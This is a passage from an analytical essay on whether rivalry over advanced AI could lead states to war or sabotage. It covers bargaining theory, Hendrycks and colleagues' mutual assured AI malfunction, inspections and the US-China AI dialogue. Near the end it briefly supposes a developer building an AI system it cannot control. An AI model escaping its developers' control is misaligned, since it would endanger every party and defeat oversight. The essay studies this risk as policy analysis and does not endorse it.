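A decisive strategic advantage could remove that protection. If AI let one country disable another's nuclear weapons with little loss to itself, the loser could no longer count on keeping anything, and even a terrible war might look better than waiting. The incentive to strike first therefore depends heavily on whether AI could make a nuclear power defenceless, and on whether that power's government believes so in time to act. A large advantage that fell short of this would give far less reason to attack.

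A leading power may also choose not to use its advantage, even when it expects a rival to catch up. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it expected the Soviet Union to build them too. Bertrand Russell proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. The United States neither attacked the Soviet Union to stop it from building a bomb nor used its monopoly to take over the world. However, its advantage may not have been decisive, because it had very few bombs at first.

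### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that sees a rival making a bid for superintelligence will sabotage it, which would be less damaging than war. The state might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then physically attack data centres if those failed. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Perhaps no state will make a bid if each expects its own to fail.

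In Powell's formula, an attack that destroys only 5% of the value at stake is worthwhile whenever the expected shift in power exceeds about 5 percentage points. This helps explain why sabotage could be tempting long before war would be. But war in his model settles the dispute permanently, while sabotage may delay a rival by only a few months.

The analogy with nuclear weapons is weak in an important respect. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack that everyone can see, while sabotage has to come before the feared event, at a point nobody has defined. A state that waits for clear evidence may act too late, but if it acts early, it may be attacking ordinary research. Some of the most important progress could also be in software, which would not change how a data centre looks from outside.

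Sabotage may also fail to stop a determined rival. Developers can keep copies of their models in several places, repair their equipment, and move research to better-protected sites. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its secret effort to build a nuclear weapon. The target of a failed attack on an AI project would likewise have new reasons to speed up its work and hide it. If it had nuclear weapons, it might treat a missile aimed at a data centre as the start of a war.

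Hendrycks and colleagues suggest ways to reduce these dangers. States could tell one another in advance what they would attack and how far they would escalate. They could build data centres far from cities and allow inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones. These measures would help, but inspections require much of the trust that sabotage is supposed to replace. Sabotage seems most useful as a threat that makes governments willing to negotiate. Using it routinely to slow a rival carries a serious risk of war.

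### Where the comparison with AI rivals holds

Among both civilizations and AI rivals, a party that waits may lose its chance to act, and its rival can't easily guarantee that it will be harmless later. Most differences between the two cases make peace easier for AI rivals on Earth.

An AI rival might notice a change within months rather than decades, because satellites can photograph a new data centre as workers build it, and governments can learn from published models, chip purchases, spies and former employees. If a shift in power takes two years and the two sides can revise their bargain every three months, they have eight chances to adjust, compared with one if the shift takes only three months. A slower takeoff therefore reduces the danger. But secret software progress could be almost as hard for a rival to detect as a distant civilization's progress is for an astronomer.

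**Whether the technology spreads.** A civilization can't copy an invention it has never heard of, but AI developers can learn from rivals by reading their papers, hiring their staff and testing their products. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. Developers that expect to catch up that soon have less reason to attack. But a four-month gap could matter much more during an intelligence explosion. In the software model, with r at 1.2 and a first doubling that takes one month, efficiency would rise 32-fold in that time. Developers could also keep their best models private, leaving rivals nothing recent to copy.

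Civilizations that meet at random probably differ in age by many millions of years, but the United States and China are near-peers with nuclear weapons, so either could retaliate even if it lost the AI race. In the simulation, non-hostile civilizations struck most of the much weaker neighbours they found but hardly any of their peers. The main players on Earth also know about one another, so they have less to fear from unseen parties, though a known third country could still gain from a fight between the two leaders.

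Fearon points out that a rising state can avoid attack by limiting its own new strength. European states did something similar when they let rivals take territory to balance their own conquests. A country ahead in AI could cap its largest training runs or share some of what it gained. Advanced AI currently needs large numbers of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could help check a promised cap by measuring both, at least at sites they knew about. A civilization light-years away could promise to stop growing but would struggle to prove that it had.

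However, inspection can reveal information that helps a rival. Fearon describes how Japan, preparing for war with Russia in 1904, had a much better army than Russia realized. Proving this might have won concessions, but it would also have revealed how Japan planned to fight. An AI developer has a similar problem if evidence that its systems are safe or limited would also help a rival copy or sabotage them. A treaty would therefore work best with checks that reveal how much computing power a project uses without revealing its methods.

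Governments have so far done little of this. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced in September 2026 a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. The next exchange is due by November. A channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't by itself commit either country to limit what it builds. The two governments can at least discuss this commitment problem quickly, while distant civilizations might wait a century for a reply.

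Luo Ji assumes that a civilization controls the technology from its own leap, but an AI developer might build a system it can't control. Its rivals would then be in danger even if the developer were trustworthy, and threatening the developer wouldn't deter the AI. This could make an attack more likely, because a government might want to stop a friendly country's project as well as an enemy's.

The risk of losing control of the AI could also make an agreement easier to reach. If the winner of the race has a 40% chance of losing control, winning is worth at most 60% as much as it would be without that risk, and both sides have a reason to slow down even if they don't trust each other. This works only if both governments take the risk seriously. A government that thinks it can control the AI, and that its rival is only pretending to worry, would still want to win.
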